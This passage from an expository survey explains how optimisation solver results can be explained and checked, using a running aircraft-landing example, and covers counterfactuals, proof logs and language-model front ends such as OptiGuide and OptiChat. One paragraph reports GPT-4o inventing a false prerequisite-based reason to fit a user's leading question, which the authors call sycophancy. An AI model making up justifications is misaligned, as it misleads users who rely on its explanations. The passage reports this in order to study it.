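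In the landing example, shadow prices can explain the landing times but not the landing order. Once the order is fixed as BCA, choosing the times is a linear problem. Cutting the required separation by one minute would lower the objective value by 4, because C would land one minute earlier and A two minutes earlier. This rate holds until the separation falls to 2 minutes, where ABC and BCA both have an objective value of 7. Below that, ABC is the better order. A controller who knows only the shadow price of 4 cannot tell why the solver chose BCA, or that the choice would change at 2 minutes.

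Even a correct proof of optimality may not help much in explaining a solution. Aigner, Goerigk and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Data-Driven Explainability in Mathematical Optimization*, note that a few problems have proofs that anyone can follow. For example, to show that you have picked the ten cheapest items from a list, you only need the price of the tenth cheapest. For most problems, they argue, the proof is as hard to understand as the solution. The review *Interpretable Optimization* (2025) gives an example from electricity network planning, where the solution does not show which proposed new lines relieve congestion and which connect renewable generation.

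### Requirements that cannot all be met

Sometimes a solver returns no solution because none satisfies every constraint. The controller then has to relax or drop at least one constraint, and needs to know which ones conflict.

Suppose the controller wants aircraft A, B and C all to land by minute 4. This is impossible because, with 3 minutes between landings, the last aircraft can't land before minute 6. Any two of them can land in time, with A at 0 and B at 3, A at 0 and C at 3, or B at 1 and C at 4. If we treat the separation rule and the earliest landing times as fixed, the three deadlines form an irreducible infeasible subset, because dropping any one of them removes the conflict.

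A solver can find such a subset by deletion. It removes one requirement and checks whether the others still conflict. If they do, the conflict does not depend on that requirement, and the solver leaves it out. If they don't, the solver puts it back. Suppose the controller has also asked for A to land before B:

| Requirement removed | Can the aircraft meet the others? | What the solver does |
|---|---|---|
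| A before B | No | Leaves it out |
| A by minute 4 | Yes: B at 1, C at 4, A at 7 | Puts it back |
| B by minute 4 | Yes: A at 0, C at 3, B at 6 | Puts it back |
| C by minute 4 | Yes: A at 0, B at 3, C at 6 | Puts it back |

The three deadlines remain. The method needs only one check per requirement, although each check can be a hard problem in its own right.

The answer depends on the order of the checks. If the solver removes A's deadline first, the other three requirements still conflict, because either B or C will be late if A lands before B. The solver therefore leaves A's deadline out and ends with a different subset, which consists of the deadlines for B and C and the requirement that A land before B. A controller who sees only the conflict between the three deadlines might drop A's deadline, but the problem would still have no solution.

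Eifler, Hoffmann and colleagues, whose work on plan properties appeared in the previous section, deal with this by looking for every minimal conflict. They study planning problems with more goals than any plan can achieve, and their method lists each smallest set of goals that no plan can achieve together. The controller's four requirements contain exactly two such sets, the ones that deletion found. Breaking both of them leaves three options:

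- Give up B's deadline. The solver returns ACB, at a cost of 17.
- Give up C's deadline. The solver returns ABC, at a cost of 14.
- Give up both A's deadline and the requirement that A land before B. The solver returns BCA, at a cost of 11.

The cheapest option gives up two requirements instead of one, so the controller needs to see the costs as well as the conflicts. With more goals, the list of conflicts can become too long to read, since ten goals can have up to 252 minimal conflicts.

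Infeasible subsets can also explain why an alternative is not optimal. To answer "why not A first?", the solver adds the requirements that A lands first and that the total cost is at most 11. These conflict because landing A first costs at least 14. The X-MILP method from the first section, which compares a solution with the user's alternative, searches for the constraints that cause such a conflict and presents them as a graph.

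None of this shows how much a requirement would have to change. *Counterfactual Explanations for Linear Optimization* (Kurtz, Birbil and den Hertog, 2024) discusses the smallest change to the data that would make an impossible problem solvable, such as the smallest increase in capacity that would let a network carry all its traffic. In the landing example, all three aircraft could land by minute 4 if the separation were 2 minutes. Alternatively, the controller could keep the separation and move C's deadline to minute 6.

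### How far the data would have to change

Kurtz and colleagues treat this as a special case of a counterfactual explanation, which is the smallest change to the data that would have made another solution the best one. Suppose the controller asks what would make first come, first served (ABC) the best order. If each minute of A's delay costs $a$, BCA costs $4 + 7a$. ABC costs 14 for any $a$, because A lands on time. The two costs are equal when $a = 10/7$, or about 1.43, and every other order costs more then. The explanation is therefore "ABC would have been joint best if a minute of A's delay had cost 1.43 instead of 1".

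This helps a controller who doubts the data. BCA is a fragile choice if the delay costs are rough estimates and A's could easily be 50% too low, but a safe one if A's airline has a contract that sets the cost at 1.

In the notation of the first section, with $\hat\theta$ for the current data, the general problem is

$$\min_{\theta,\,x} \; \delta(\theta, \hat\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x \in \arg\min_{z \in X(\theta)} f(z;\theta), \quad x \in D, \quad \theta \in H.$$

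Here $D$ contains the solutions the person would like to see, $H$ contains the changes to the data that count as possible, and $\delta$ measures the size of a change. The first condition requires $x$ to be optimal for the changed data, so this is a bilevel problem, meaning that one optimisation problem contains another.

The explanation depends on the choice of $H$ and $\delta$. Reducing the separation from 3 minutes to 2 would also make ABC joint best. If $\delta$ simply added up the changes, it would count this as a larger change than increasing a delay cost by 0.43, although minutes and costs are not comparable. The separation is also a safety rule, so it probably shouldn't be in $H$. Aydın and colleagues warn against explanations based on things that nobody can change, such as telling a rejected job applicant that they would have succeeded if they had been younger.

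Kurtz and colleagues distinguish three kinds of counterfactual:

- **Weak**: at least one optimal solution for the changed data is in $D$. In the landing example, $a = 10/7$ is enough.
- **Strong**: every optimal solution for the changed data is in $D$. Any $a$ above 10/7 works, but there is no smallest such value, because you can always get a little closer to 10/7.
- **Relative**: some solution in $D$ costs at most a chosen multiple of the original optimum, whether or not it is optimal. If the controller accepts a cost of 14 instead of 11, ABC qualifies without any change to the data.

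Relative counterfactuals are the easiest to compute, but they can mislead. If the allowed cost is 11, the smallest change to the delay costs that brings ABC within this limit is to lower C's from 2 to 1.25. BCA would then cost 9.5, so the solver would still choose it over ABC.

Something similar happened when Kurtz and colleagues tested a small version of the problem of buying food for aid programmes. The cheapest food basket contained only wheat, all from one of two suppliers. The other supplier might ask how far she would have to change her prices to sell at least 100 grams of beans and 250 grams of rice. The relative counterfactual reduced her wheat price from 500 to 29. At that price, the solver's basket included her wheat but none of her beans or rice. The weak counterfactual reduced her bean price from 1,434 to 150 and her rice price from 1,336 to 75. This produced a tie, which the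 solver happened to resolve in favour of her competitor. The search for a strong counterfactual found none in two hours.

When Kurtz and colleagues also allowed changes to the food's nutritional content, the solver did find a strong counterfactual, but it made the beans free and removed all their calories. The smallest change can be unrealistic if the limits in $H$ allow it.

The nested problem is hard even when the original is linear. The data values that produce the desired result can form separate regions, so a search that improves its answer step by step can get stuck in the wrong one. On the full version of the food problem, relative counterfactuals took milliseconds to compute, and weak ones sometimes took up to a minute. The calculations for strong ones were so unstable that Kurtz and colleagues often could not verify the results.

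The problem is harder still when the decisions are yes-or-no. *Counterfactual Explanations for Integer Optimization Problems* (Engelhardt, Kurtz and colleagues, 2025) proves that deciding whether a counterfactual exists is $\Sigma_2^P$-complete, even if only one constraint can change. This is the same complexity class as finding a shortest explanation in model reconciliation. Here, one must find a change to the data and check it against all the other solutions that might be better after the change.

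Their algorithms avoid listing every challenge in advance. In the simplest case, where only the objective can change, the algorithm finds the smallest change that makes the desired solution at least as good as the alternatives on a short list, then solves the original problem with the changed data. If this produces a solution better than the desired one, the algorithm adds it to the list and repeats the process.

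Suppose the controller wants ABC and only C's delay cost can change. With BCA as the only alternative on the list, the smallest change is to lower C's cost from 2 to 0.5, which makes both orders cost 8. But when the solver tries this cost, it finds that BAC costs 6.5. C's cost must be at least 2 for ABC to be as good as BAC, and at most 0.5 for ABC to be as good as BCA. No value satisfies both conditions, so there is no counterfactual of this kind. The controller learns that no delay cost for C can justify first come, first served.

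Engelhardt and colleagues tested their algorithms on 960 cases based on the knapsack problem, which involves choosing items by cost and weight. Each case had between 10 and 40 items, and the weights and the required total could change by up to 5%. They found an optimal counterfactual for 668 cases, established that none existed for 250, and reached the limit of ten hours per case on the other 42.

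The smallest change that would alter the solution may involve a part of the problem that the person never asked about. In one example, the shortest route within a toll budget runs through a city centre, and the smallest change that would move it elsewhere is to lower the toll on a different road by one unit. This is useful to someone who sets tolls, but a driver who wanted to know what was wrong with the centre would learn little from it.

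*Decision-Tree Surrogates for Weak Counterfactual Explanations in Integer Optimization* offers a faster, approximate method. It tries many random changes to the data, trains a decision tree to separate those that produce the desired result from those that don't, and uses the tree to look for smaller changes. To check a change, it solves the problem twice, once normally and once with only the desired solutions allowed. If the two optimal values are equal, the change is a weak counterfactual. On 125 knapsack cases where both methods found an answer, the faster method took a median of 21 seconds, compared with 989 seconds for the exact method, and the median change was less than 3% larger. The comparison is not exact, because the faster method could also use fractional changes. In another 13 cases, only the exact method found a counterfactual.

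Kurtz and colleagues note that it is usually much easier to add the desired feature and solve the problem again, as Krarup and colleagues do. They recommend using both approaches.

Counterfactuals seem best suited to people who can change their own data, such as a supplier who can lower a price. A controller usually can't change the delay costs, but may know whether they are wrong. Aydın and colleagues also argue that working through a series of hypothetical changes can make a frustrated user more dissatisfied.

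### Approximating the solver near the current data

A counterfactual describes one change that would alter the solution. Sensitivity methods describe how the solution tends to respond to many small changes. CLEMO, the method by Otto and colleagues that the first section mentioned, does this in four steps:

1. Generate many versions of the problem with slightly different data. Otto and colleagues usually used 1,000.
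2. Run the solver on each version and record the solution and its objective value.
3. Give more weight to the versions closest to the real problem.
4. Fit a simple formula for the objective value and one for each decision.

LIME-style methods fit each formula separately, whereas CLEMO fits them all together. If $h(\theta)$ is the solver's output, $g_f(\theta)$ the predicted objective value, $g_x(\theta)$ the predicted decisions and $g(\theta)$ all these predictions together, CLEMO minimises

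$$\sum_i w_i \Big[ \ell\big(g(\theta_i), h(\theta_i)\big) + \lambda_1 \big(g_f(\theta_i) - f(g_x(\theta_i);\theta_i)\big)^2 + \lambda_2\, d\big(g_x(\theta_i), X(\theta_i)\big) \Big].$$

The first term measures how far the predictions are from what the solver did. The second is large if the predicted objective value differs from the value of the predicted decisions. The third, $d$, measures how badly those decisions break the constraints. The weights $w_i$ come from step 3, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ balance the penalties.

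CLEMO needs the solver's outputs and a written form of the problem, but not the solver's internal workings. It can therefore explain heuristic solvers, for which shadow prices may not exist.

Otto and colleagues tested CLEMO on 40 knapsack problems with 25 items, in which the solver could take fractions of items. Compared with separate linear formulas, CLEMO reduced constraint violations by more than 99% and mismatches with the objective by 58 to 67%, but its prediction error was 10 to 12% higher. On a delivery problem with 16 customers and four vehicles, which they solved with a heuristic from Google, it reduced constraint violations by only about 3% and mismatches with the objective by about 5%. So for the kind of routing problem a dispatcher might face, CLEMO's formulas still described routes that violated the constraints almost as badly as those from the separate formulas.

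The results also depend on which random versions of the problem are sampled. Otto and colleagues repeated the sampling ten times and measured how consistently the five most influential inputs were ranked in the same order, on a scale from 0 to 5. CLEMO's average scores for the different types of knapsack problem ranged from 2.3 to 3.4, similar to those for separate formulas. A controller who asked for the same explanation twice could therefore see the inputs ranked differently.

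An explanation for the delivery problem might be that the total distance depends mostly on the customers furthest from the depot. This could help a planner decide which data to check first, but it does not compare the routes with any others. In the landing example, if only A's delay cost varied, with a standard deviation of 0.2, it would exceed 1.43, the point at which ABC becomes best, in only about 16 of 1,000 versions. The fitted formulas would mostly describe how the cost of BCA changes, and would contain almost no information about the alternative the controller had in mind.

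### Making solutions similar to past ones

Aigner and colleagues, and Goerigk and Hartisch (2022) in *A Framework for Inherently Interpretable Optimization Models*, doubt that people who face a complex problem will have an alternative solution in mind for a contrastive explanation. They propose instead to change what the solver looks for, so that it returns solutions that are easier to justify but have a worse objective value.

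Aigner and colleagues justify a solution by pointing to similar situations in the past in which people used a similar solution. Their solver minimises

$$\alpha f(x) + (1-\alpha) \sum_i \lambda_i \, d(x, x_i),$$

where $x_i$ is the solution from past case $i$ and $d$ measures how much the new solution differs from it. The weight $\lambda_i$ is larger for cases that resemble the current one, and can be negative if people regard the old solution as a bad one. The designer chooses $\alpha$ to balance the objective against similarity.

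Suppose that controllers always used ABC in similar past situations, and that we add a penalty of $w$ for each aircraft whose position differs from that order. ABC still scores 14, but BCA moves all three aircraft, so it scores $11 + 3w$. If $w$ is above 1, the solver returns ABC, and the explanation can cite the past cases. Without the penalty, ABC scores 3 more than BCA, but as with MEGA in the previous section, the controller may never learn about BCA.

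Aigner and colleagues measured the loss on real data, using travel speeds on a Chicago road network with 538 junctions and 1,287 road segments. The solver looked for the fastest route between two points and compared it with the routes from the five most similar earlier situations at about the same time of day. Over 50 test cases, making the route as similar as possible to past ones added less than 3% to the travel time on average. The loss was small partly because the fastest routes were already fairly similar to the past ones.

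The loss was larger on an artificial network of two street grids joined by three bridges. Reaching 90% of the best possible similarity score added about 20% to the cost. When similarity depended only on which bridge the route used, reaching a perfect score added about 10%. The added cost of an explainable solution therefore depends on how varied the situations are and on which features the similarity measure uses.

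A poor choice of features can also make the explanation worthless. Aigner and colleagues point out that a feature such as "the route uses a road that leaves the starting point" would justify any route perfectly, because every route has it. They also warn that a solver that copies past rosters may unfairly keep giving the same people the unpopular shifts. Their similarity score is a formula, so a perfect score does not show that a driver would find the route easier to accept.

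### Choosing solutions by a simple rule

Goerigk and Hartisch replace the solver's case-by-case choice with a short decision tree. The solver chooses in advance a few questions about the data and one solution for each combination of answers, to minimise the total objective value over a set of likely situations. When a new situation arises, anyone can answer the questions and look up the solution.

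In their example, a manager has to choose two of five projects, and the costs vary. The best tree with two questions gives this rule:

| | Project 3 costs 6 or less | Project 3 costs more than 6 |
|---|---|---|
| **Project 2 costs 5.5 or less** | Choose 2 and 3 | Choose 2 and 5 |
| **Project 2 costs more than 5.5** | Choose 3 and 5 | Choose 1 and 5 |

Following the rule costs a total of 63 over the ten cost scenarios in the example, 19% more than the 53 it would cost to choose the best pair separately in each scenario. The rule gives the best pair in six scenarios, but in one it gives a pair that costs 8 when the best pair costs 4. A manager who follows the rule correctly may not notice that this is one of the bad cases, because the rule does not use the cost of project 4.

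A loss of 19% in a small illustration is weak evidence about larger problems. Goerigk and Hartisch report that, in shortest-path experiments with random and real data, the loss from using a simple rule can be very small.

The rule can be exact if few things vary. If A's delay cost is the only uncertain number in the landing example, one question is enough to choose between BCA (cost below 10/7) and ABC (cost above 10/7). The counterfactual explanation gave the same threshold. With different aircraft arriving all day, however, a short tree would have to ignore most of the data.

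A tree can also have a formula at each end point instead of a fixed solution. *Interpretable Optimization* describes such a tree for scheduling power stations, with linear formulas for how much each station should produce. The formulas also show how the stations would share a small increase in demand, so an operator gets some of the information that shadow prices provide in linear problems.

Goerigk and Hartisch fit their rules to situations collected beforehand. They expect a rule to perform well in new situations of the same kind, but it may not cover an unusual one, such as a medical emergency.

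## Which errors an explanation can reveal in principle

The methods in the last two sections explain a solution in terms of the solver's own model. If the model is wrong, an explanation can describe it accurately and still lead the controller to accept a bad solution. A solution can go wrong in four ways:

- **Wrong data**: a figure in the model is false, such as an aircraft's delay cost.
- **A missing constraint**: the model leaves out a condition that a usable solution must meet.
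- **A mismatched objective**: the solver minimises something other than what the controller cares about.
- **A solver failure**: the solver stops before it finds the best solution, or a bug or rounding error leads it to a wrong one.

In the first three cases, the solver may have found the best possible answer to the problem it received.

### Wrong data

Suppose a minute of A's delay really costs 2, but someone entered 1.

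| Order | Cost according to the solver | True cost |
|---|---|---|
| ABC | 14 | 14 |
| ACB | 17 | 17 |
| BAC | 14 | 18 |
| BCA | 11 | 18 |
| CAB | 26 | 31 |
| CBA | 20 | 28 |

The solver returns BCA, although ABC is really the best order. If the controller asks "why not A first?", a contrastive explanation would be "putting A first is worse by 3". This is faithful to the model, and the controller can redo the sums without finding a mistake. But putting A first would really be better by 4, so the controller has dropped a justified doubt because of the explanation.

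A controller who knows that A's delay costs 2 per minute would see the error in a display of the delay costs. The counterfactual explanation from the previous section, that ABC becomes joint best when A's delay costs 1.43 per minute, would also expose it, because the controller can tell that the solver should have preferred ABC. Model reconciliation could make things worse by "correcting" the controller's figure from 2 to 1.

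A display of all the data for twenty aircraft would be too long to check, so it helps to show only the figures behind a particular comparison. *CE-MRS* (Schneider, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested explanations of this kind on plans with planted data errors. People fixed 62.7% of the errors with these explanations and 29.5% with contrastive explanations that showed less of the data, but they were no better at judging whether the whole plan was right.

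A false figure also doesn't always make the solution wrong. If A's delay really cost 1.2, BCA would cost 12.4 and still be the best order. A controller who spots a false figure therefore needs to correct it and rerun the solver before rejecting the solution.

In all these cases, the controller has to know something that the model does not contain. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about language models. It measured how well their justifications help people tell right answers from wrong ones, and found that improving the justifications required outside information about the subject.

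### A missing constraint

Now suppose the delay costs are correct, but A has only enough fuel to wait 5 minutes and nobody has entered this limit. BCA makes A wait 7 minutes, so the controller can't use it.

An explanation of what the solution does, such as "A waits seven minutes so that B can land on time", would expose the problem to a controller who knows about the fuel. A list of the model's constraints would be less helpful, because the separation rule and the earliest landing times are both correct and the controller would have to notice that something is missing. Shadow prices and infeasible subsets cannot reveal the omission, because they only cover constraints in the model. Once the controller has noticed the problem, adding the restriction "A waits at most 5 minutes" produces ABC or BAC, both with an objective value of 14.

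A constraint can also get lost when software rewrites a model to make it easier to solve. *RPX* (2026) proposes certificates that establish how two versions of a model are related, whereas most earlier certificates cover a result about a single version. Such a certificate could reveal that a constraint was lost in the rewriting, but not that one was missing from the original model.

### A mismatched objective

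A controller may care about total minutes of delay while the solver minimises weighted cost. The answer "ABC costs 3 more" is then correct but irrelevant to the controller, who would prefer ABC because it has less total delay.

Fox and colleagues suggest using a separate plan-checking program to score the solver's plan and the user's alternative on the measure the user has in mind. They consider this important in practice because, for problems that involve time and numerical quantities, several planners can minimise total duration but almost none can minimise other measures, such as total cost. A user may therefore receive a plan that is best on a measure the planner can handle rather than on the one the user has in mind. Scoring both plans on the user's measure reveals the mismatch, but a third plan may be better than both, and finding it requires a new search.

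Another approach, inverse optimisation, works backwards from the controller's choices. *On the Complexity of Inverse Mixed Integer Linear Optimization* (Bulut and Ralphs, 2021) defines it as finding the objective closest to the current one that would make a given solution optimal. If a controller repeatedly overrides the solver to land one airline's aircraft first, the method can estimate the delay costs that would justify this. However, it can confuse one kind of error with another. If the controller chose the landing order ABC because A was short of fuel, inverse optimisation would attribute the choice to a higher delay cost for A.

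### A solver failure

Suppose the data, constraints and objective are correct, but the solver returns the order ABC, with an objective value of 14, when BCA would give 11 and lower is better. Displaying the model would not reveal this error, because the model is correct. A contrastive question can reveal it only if the alternative it raises allows a better solution, as "why not B first?" does here.

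Solvers can also report that a solution is optimal when it isn't. *Verifying Integer Programming Results* (Cheung, Gleixner and Steffy, 2016) describes such errors as rare and gives two main causes. Most solvers round numbers to a limited number of digits as they calculate, and their code can run to several hundred thousand lines, so it may contain bugs. In tests reported in *Efficient and Reliable Hitting-Set Computations for the Implicit Hitting Set Approach* (Ihalainen, Vandesande and colleagues, 2025), a commercial solver wrongly reported optimality nine times, on four problems. Exact arithmetic avoids the rounding errors but is slow. The same paper cites a comparison in which an exact solver took about eight times as long as its ordinary counterpart.

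### Why optimality is harder to check than feasibility

To check that BCA is feasible, a controller only needs to confirm that no aircraft lands before its earliest time and that the gaps between consecutive landings are long enough. For twenty aircraft, this takes 39 small checks. Confirming that an order of twenty aircraft is optimal requires ruling out more than two quintillion other orders, unless there is a shortcut.

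For linear problems, the shadow prices in the previous section give a short proof that a solution is optimal. Cheung and colleagues point out that when some quantities must be whole numbers, as in yes-or-no decisions, a short proof may not exist. A proof counts as short if its length grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

Confirming that 11 is the optimal cost requires a "yes" to both "Is there an order that costs at most 11?" and "Does every order cost at least 11?" The first question is in NP, the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. Here, the order BCA is that proof. The second question is in coNP, the class for which every "no" has such a proof, because a single lower-cost order would prove the "no".

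*CASP* (2026) shows that the optimal solutions to a hard problem cannot all have short proofs of optimality unless NP = coNP. If they did, you could prove that every solution costs at least $k$ by presenting an optimal solution that costs at least $k$, along with its proof of optimality. Anyone could check both quickly. For hard problems, every question in coNP can be turned into one of this form, so coNP would lie inside NP and the two classes would be equal.

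Most computer scientists believe that the classes differ, but nobody has proved it. A proof that they differ would also settle the more famous question of whether P equals NP. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post by the theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, describes that question as still open in December. Fortnow notes that even if P and NP differ, solvers may work well on the problems people care about. Likewise, a particular morning's landing schedule may have a short proof even if short proofs don't exist in general.

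### Bounds and optimality gaps

A solver that cannot prove its solution optimal can often still limit how far it is from the best. Suppose it has found ABC at 14 and time is running out. It can solve an easier version of the problem that ignores the separation between the second and third aircraft:

| First to land | Delays in the easier version | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A | B 2 minutes, C 1 minute | 8 |
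| B | A 4 minutes, C 2 minutes | 8 |
| C | A 5 minutes, B 4 minutes | 17 |

Dropping a constraint can never raise the lowest cost, so 8 is a lower bound: no real order costs less. The difference between 14 and 8 is the optimality gap, which solvers usually give as a percentage, here 43% of 14. The controller learns that more computing time could save at most 6. The actual saving would be 3, because BCA costs 11.

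Fox and colleagues mention that a user might ask whether ten more minutes would produce a significantly better plan. If the gap between the current plan and the solver's bound on the best possible plan is only 1%, the answer is no. A large gap does not mean the answer is yes, because the solver may already have found the best plan and need more time only to raise the bound. Many heuristic solvers provide no bound.

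### Proofs that another program can check

A faulty solver can also report a false bound. To guard against this, some solvers write a proof log, a record of their reasoning that a separate and much simpler program can check. For the landing example, the log could have four steps:

1. If A lands first, the cost is at least 14.
2. If B lands first, the cost is at least 11.
3. If C lands first, the cost is at least 17.
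4. One of the three must land first, so the cost is at least 11.

Cheung and colleagues' VIPR format works similarly. Each line follows from earlier ones by a simple rule, such as adding inequalities, rounding a limit on a whole number, or combining the results of separate cases. Even small problems can need many lines. In their example with two variables and three constraints, the proof that no solution exists adds eleven lines to the original problem.

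*The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (2025) describes a solver that can write certificates as VIPR files, with an overhead no greater than the solving time. The certificate does not cover presolving, in which the solver simplifies the problem before the main search. Checking a certificate can take much longer than writing it. For Ihalainen and colleagues' method, writing the proof added a median of 10.7% to the running time, but checking it took a median of almost six times as long as solving the problem.

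Programs routinely check whether a plan works, but certifying that a plan is optimal is "still in its infancy", according to *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (Dold, Helmert and colleagues, 2025). The paper's certificate describes a set of situations, each paired with the cost of reaching it. A checker confirms that the set contains the starting situation at zero cost, that no available action leads out of the set, and that the set contains no way to reach the goal for less than the plan's cost. Together these facts prove that no cheaper plan exists.

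These proof logs are useful to solver developers and auditors, who can run the checker themselves, but they are not meant for controllers to read. *Solution Space Partitioning for Extremal Set Theory* (2026) reports certificates for one mathematical problem that took up 14 gigabytes, and earlier researchers had estimated that a single certificate for it would exceed a terabyte. A controller could instead receive a one-line message that an independent program has confirmed the result.

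That message would cover only solver failures. If someone has entered 1 instead of 2 for A's delay cost, a certificate that BCA is optimal at 11 will still pass every check. Aydın and colleagues argue more generally that even an optimal solution should come with some assurance that the model behind it suits the decision.

### When checking is worth the effort

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the advice. Checking the advice has to take less effort than solving the problem from scratch. Otherwise the person can only trust the advice blindly, ignore it, or solve the whole problem themselves.

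Fok and Weld's main example is a maze. If an AI system claims that there is a way through and highlights a path, anyone can check the claim by following the path. But if the highlighted path runs into a wall, that doesn't prove that there is no way through. They also consider a maze with three exits, where the system recommends the exit with the shortest path. They expect that highlighting only that path would not help, but that highlighting the shortest path to each exit would. Even then, the person would have to trust that each path is the shortest to its exit. Contrastive explanations of a schedule have the same weakness. A controller can check with a few sums that BCA costs less than ABC, but this doesn't show that BCA is the best of all the orders.

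Fok and Weld reviewed 29 tasks from earlier studies. In five, explanations clearly helped the person and the AI together do better than either alone, and all five had explanations that allowed verification. In three others, the pair also did better than either alone, but they did so even without explanations. This supports the theory, although Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the results were known. The evidence is also limited because most of the tasks involved labels or factual questions, and none involved schedules.

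*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) uses the role of effort to predict that explanations should reduce overreliance more when the task is hard. It also predicts that overreliance should fall as explanations become easier to understand and as the reward for a correct decision rises. Scheduling twenty aircraft is a hard task, but an explanation of the schedule would reduce overreliance only if it is easy to check.

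The strongest objection comes from Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, who argue that an explanation can be useful without verifying anything. Let $X$ be the facts of a case, $\hat Y$ the system's advice and $Z$ an explanation computed from the two. If $R$ is the best expected result that an ideal reasoner could achieve with the given information, then

$$R_{X,\hat Y,Z} = R_{X,\hat Y}.$$

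An ideal reasoner could already have worked out the explanation, so it adds nothing for them. Its value must come from helping imperfect reasoners use information they already have. For example, a warning that the system is often unreliable may prompt people to rely more on their own knowledge, even though it doesn't verify any particular piece of advice.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Highlighting the words that had influenced the AI raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points, and highlighting random words raised it by 7. Random highlights cannot help people verify the AI's answer, but their effect may still be consistent with Fok and Weld's argument, because people were poor at the task and some of the gain may have come from following the more accurate AI more often. Fok and Weld count this experiment among those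 in which a person and an AI together did not outperform the better of the two alone. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16%, but it similarly cautions that this does not show that people became better at telling right advice from wrong.

Guo and colleagues assume that the person already has the facts the system used. A controller often lacks them, because the delay costs are inside the solver's model. Displaying A's cost of 1 therefore gives the controller new information as well as a reason to use what they already know. The controller cannot verify from this cost that BCA is the best order, but if they know that A's true cost is 2, they can spot the error in seconds.

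## Computational tests of language models that explain a solver's output

To use the methods in the previous sections, a controller has to phrase a question in the solver's terms and interpret an answer made of costs, constraints or prices. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can translate both the question and the answer. Since 2023, researchers have connected them to solvers so that a controller could type "Why isn't A landing first?" and get a reply in ordinary sentences. Most tests of these systems check whether the translation is correct.

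### From a typed question to an answer

An early system of this kind was OptiGuide, which Li, Mellou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Optimization*, developed at Microsoft. The language model in OptiGuide doesn't look for the best plan itself. It writes a short piece of code that changes the problem or looks up a result, the solver runs the code, and the language model describes the output in English. In the landing example, the steps would be:

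1. OptiGuide puts the controller's question into a longer prompt, which also describes the available functions and gives examples of other questions with the correct code.
2. The language model writes code that adds two constraints, A before B and A before C.
3. A safeguard checks the code. If the code fails to run, the language model tries again.
4. The solver solves the changed problem and returns ABC at a cost of 14, with landings at minutes 0, 3 and 6.
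5. The language model receives this result and writes a reply, such as "If A lands first, the best order is ABC, which costs 14 instead of 11. A no longer waits seven minutes, but B lands two minutes late and C waits four minutes instead of two."

This is the method of Krarup and colleagues, except that the controller types a question and receives a written answer. The costs and times come from the solver, but the language model can still make mistakes when it writes the code or the reply. Suppose the model adds only the constraint "A before C". ABC and BAC both satisfy this at a cost of 14, so the solver may return BAC. The controller might then read, correctly, that landing A first costs 14, but see a schedule in which B lands first.

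### Answers without a solver

A language model can also try to explain a solution from a description of the problem alone. Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2026), in *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces*, give an example in which this fails. Their solver plans which courses a student should take in each semester of a computing degree, and put Programming Fundamentals in semester 2. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the data and the finished plan, and asked why the course was not in semester 3. GPT-4o answered that this would violate the prerequisites of later courses. But a plan with the course in semester 3 breaks no rules and is equally good.

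The question implied that there was a reason, and the language model made one up. Lera-Leri and colleagues attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency to go along with what a user assumes. Their system, LLMxMIP, has the solver look for a plan that puts the course in semester 3 and is at least as good as the original. The solver finds one, so the system reports a tie. Semester 4, however, is impossible because the student could then not fit in two later courses, one offered only in spring and the other only in autumn.

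A single example doesn't show how often this happens. Lera-Leri and colleagues also ran their experiments in March 2025, although the paper is from October 2026, so newer models may well notice the tie. In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026) also leave the planning to a conventional planner, because they say language models cannot plan reliably. But a paper they cite, by Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, is titled *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. Even if language models become excellent planners, there is still a good reason to use a solver for the comparison: somebody else can run it again and get the same costs.

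### How often the translation is right

Li and colleagues tested OptiGuide on five problems, including staff assignment and the distribution of coffee from suppliers to shops. They wrote question templates, such as "What if we prohibit shipping from X to Y?", filled in different names, and had a language model rephrase the resulting questions. Each template usually produced 10 to 30 questions, and OptiGuide passed only if it answered all of them correctly. With GPT-4, it passed 93% of the time if the prompt contained examples from the same template. It passed at most 84% of the time with examples only from other templates, and 59% with no examples. A controller who faces an unusual situation will probably ask a question that nobody prepared an example for, so the 84% is more relevant than the 93%.

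Some failures came from ambiguous questions. For example, "Can we dock demand xc132 fifteen days earlier?" could mean earlier than today, than the planned date or than the deadline. Li and colleagues also saw code that ran without crashing but was completely wrong, for instance because it matched the wrong name. A safeguard that checks for crashes cannot catch such errors.

Chen, Constante-Flores and colleagues (2025), in *OptiChat*, tried to reduce such errors by giving the language model less code to write. OptiChat has ready-made functions for four common types of question, so the language model only chooses a function and fills in the details. For "why not" questions, the language model writes new code, because users can propose any alternative. Chen and colleagues recruited 29 people with experience in optimisation to write questions and answers about 24 optimisation models from areas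 such as manufacturing, oil refining and transport. The table shows the percentage of the 172 questions that OptiChat answered correctly with each of three OpenAI models, and the percentage for the most accurate of them, o3, without the ready-made functions. The examples apply the question types to the runway.

| Type of question | Example | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | o3 | o3 without functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
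| Diagnosing | What would let all three land by minute 4? | 84.6 | 89.7 | 89.7 | 33.3 |
| Retrieval | When does C land? | 92.3 | 94.9 | 97.4 | 84.6 |
| Sensitivity | How does the cost respond to a slightly shorter separation? | 94.4 | 94.4 | 94.4 | 0 |
| What-if | What if a minute of A's delay cost 2? | 94.9 | 84.6 | 87.2 | 92.3 |
| Why-not | Why not A first? | 54.1 | 62.2 | 78.4 | (no function) |
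| All | | 83.1 | 84.3 | 88.9 | |

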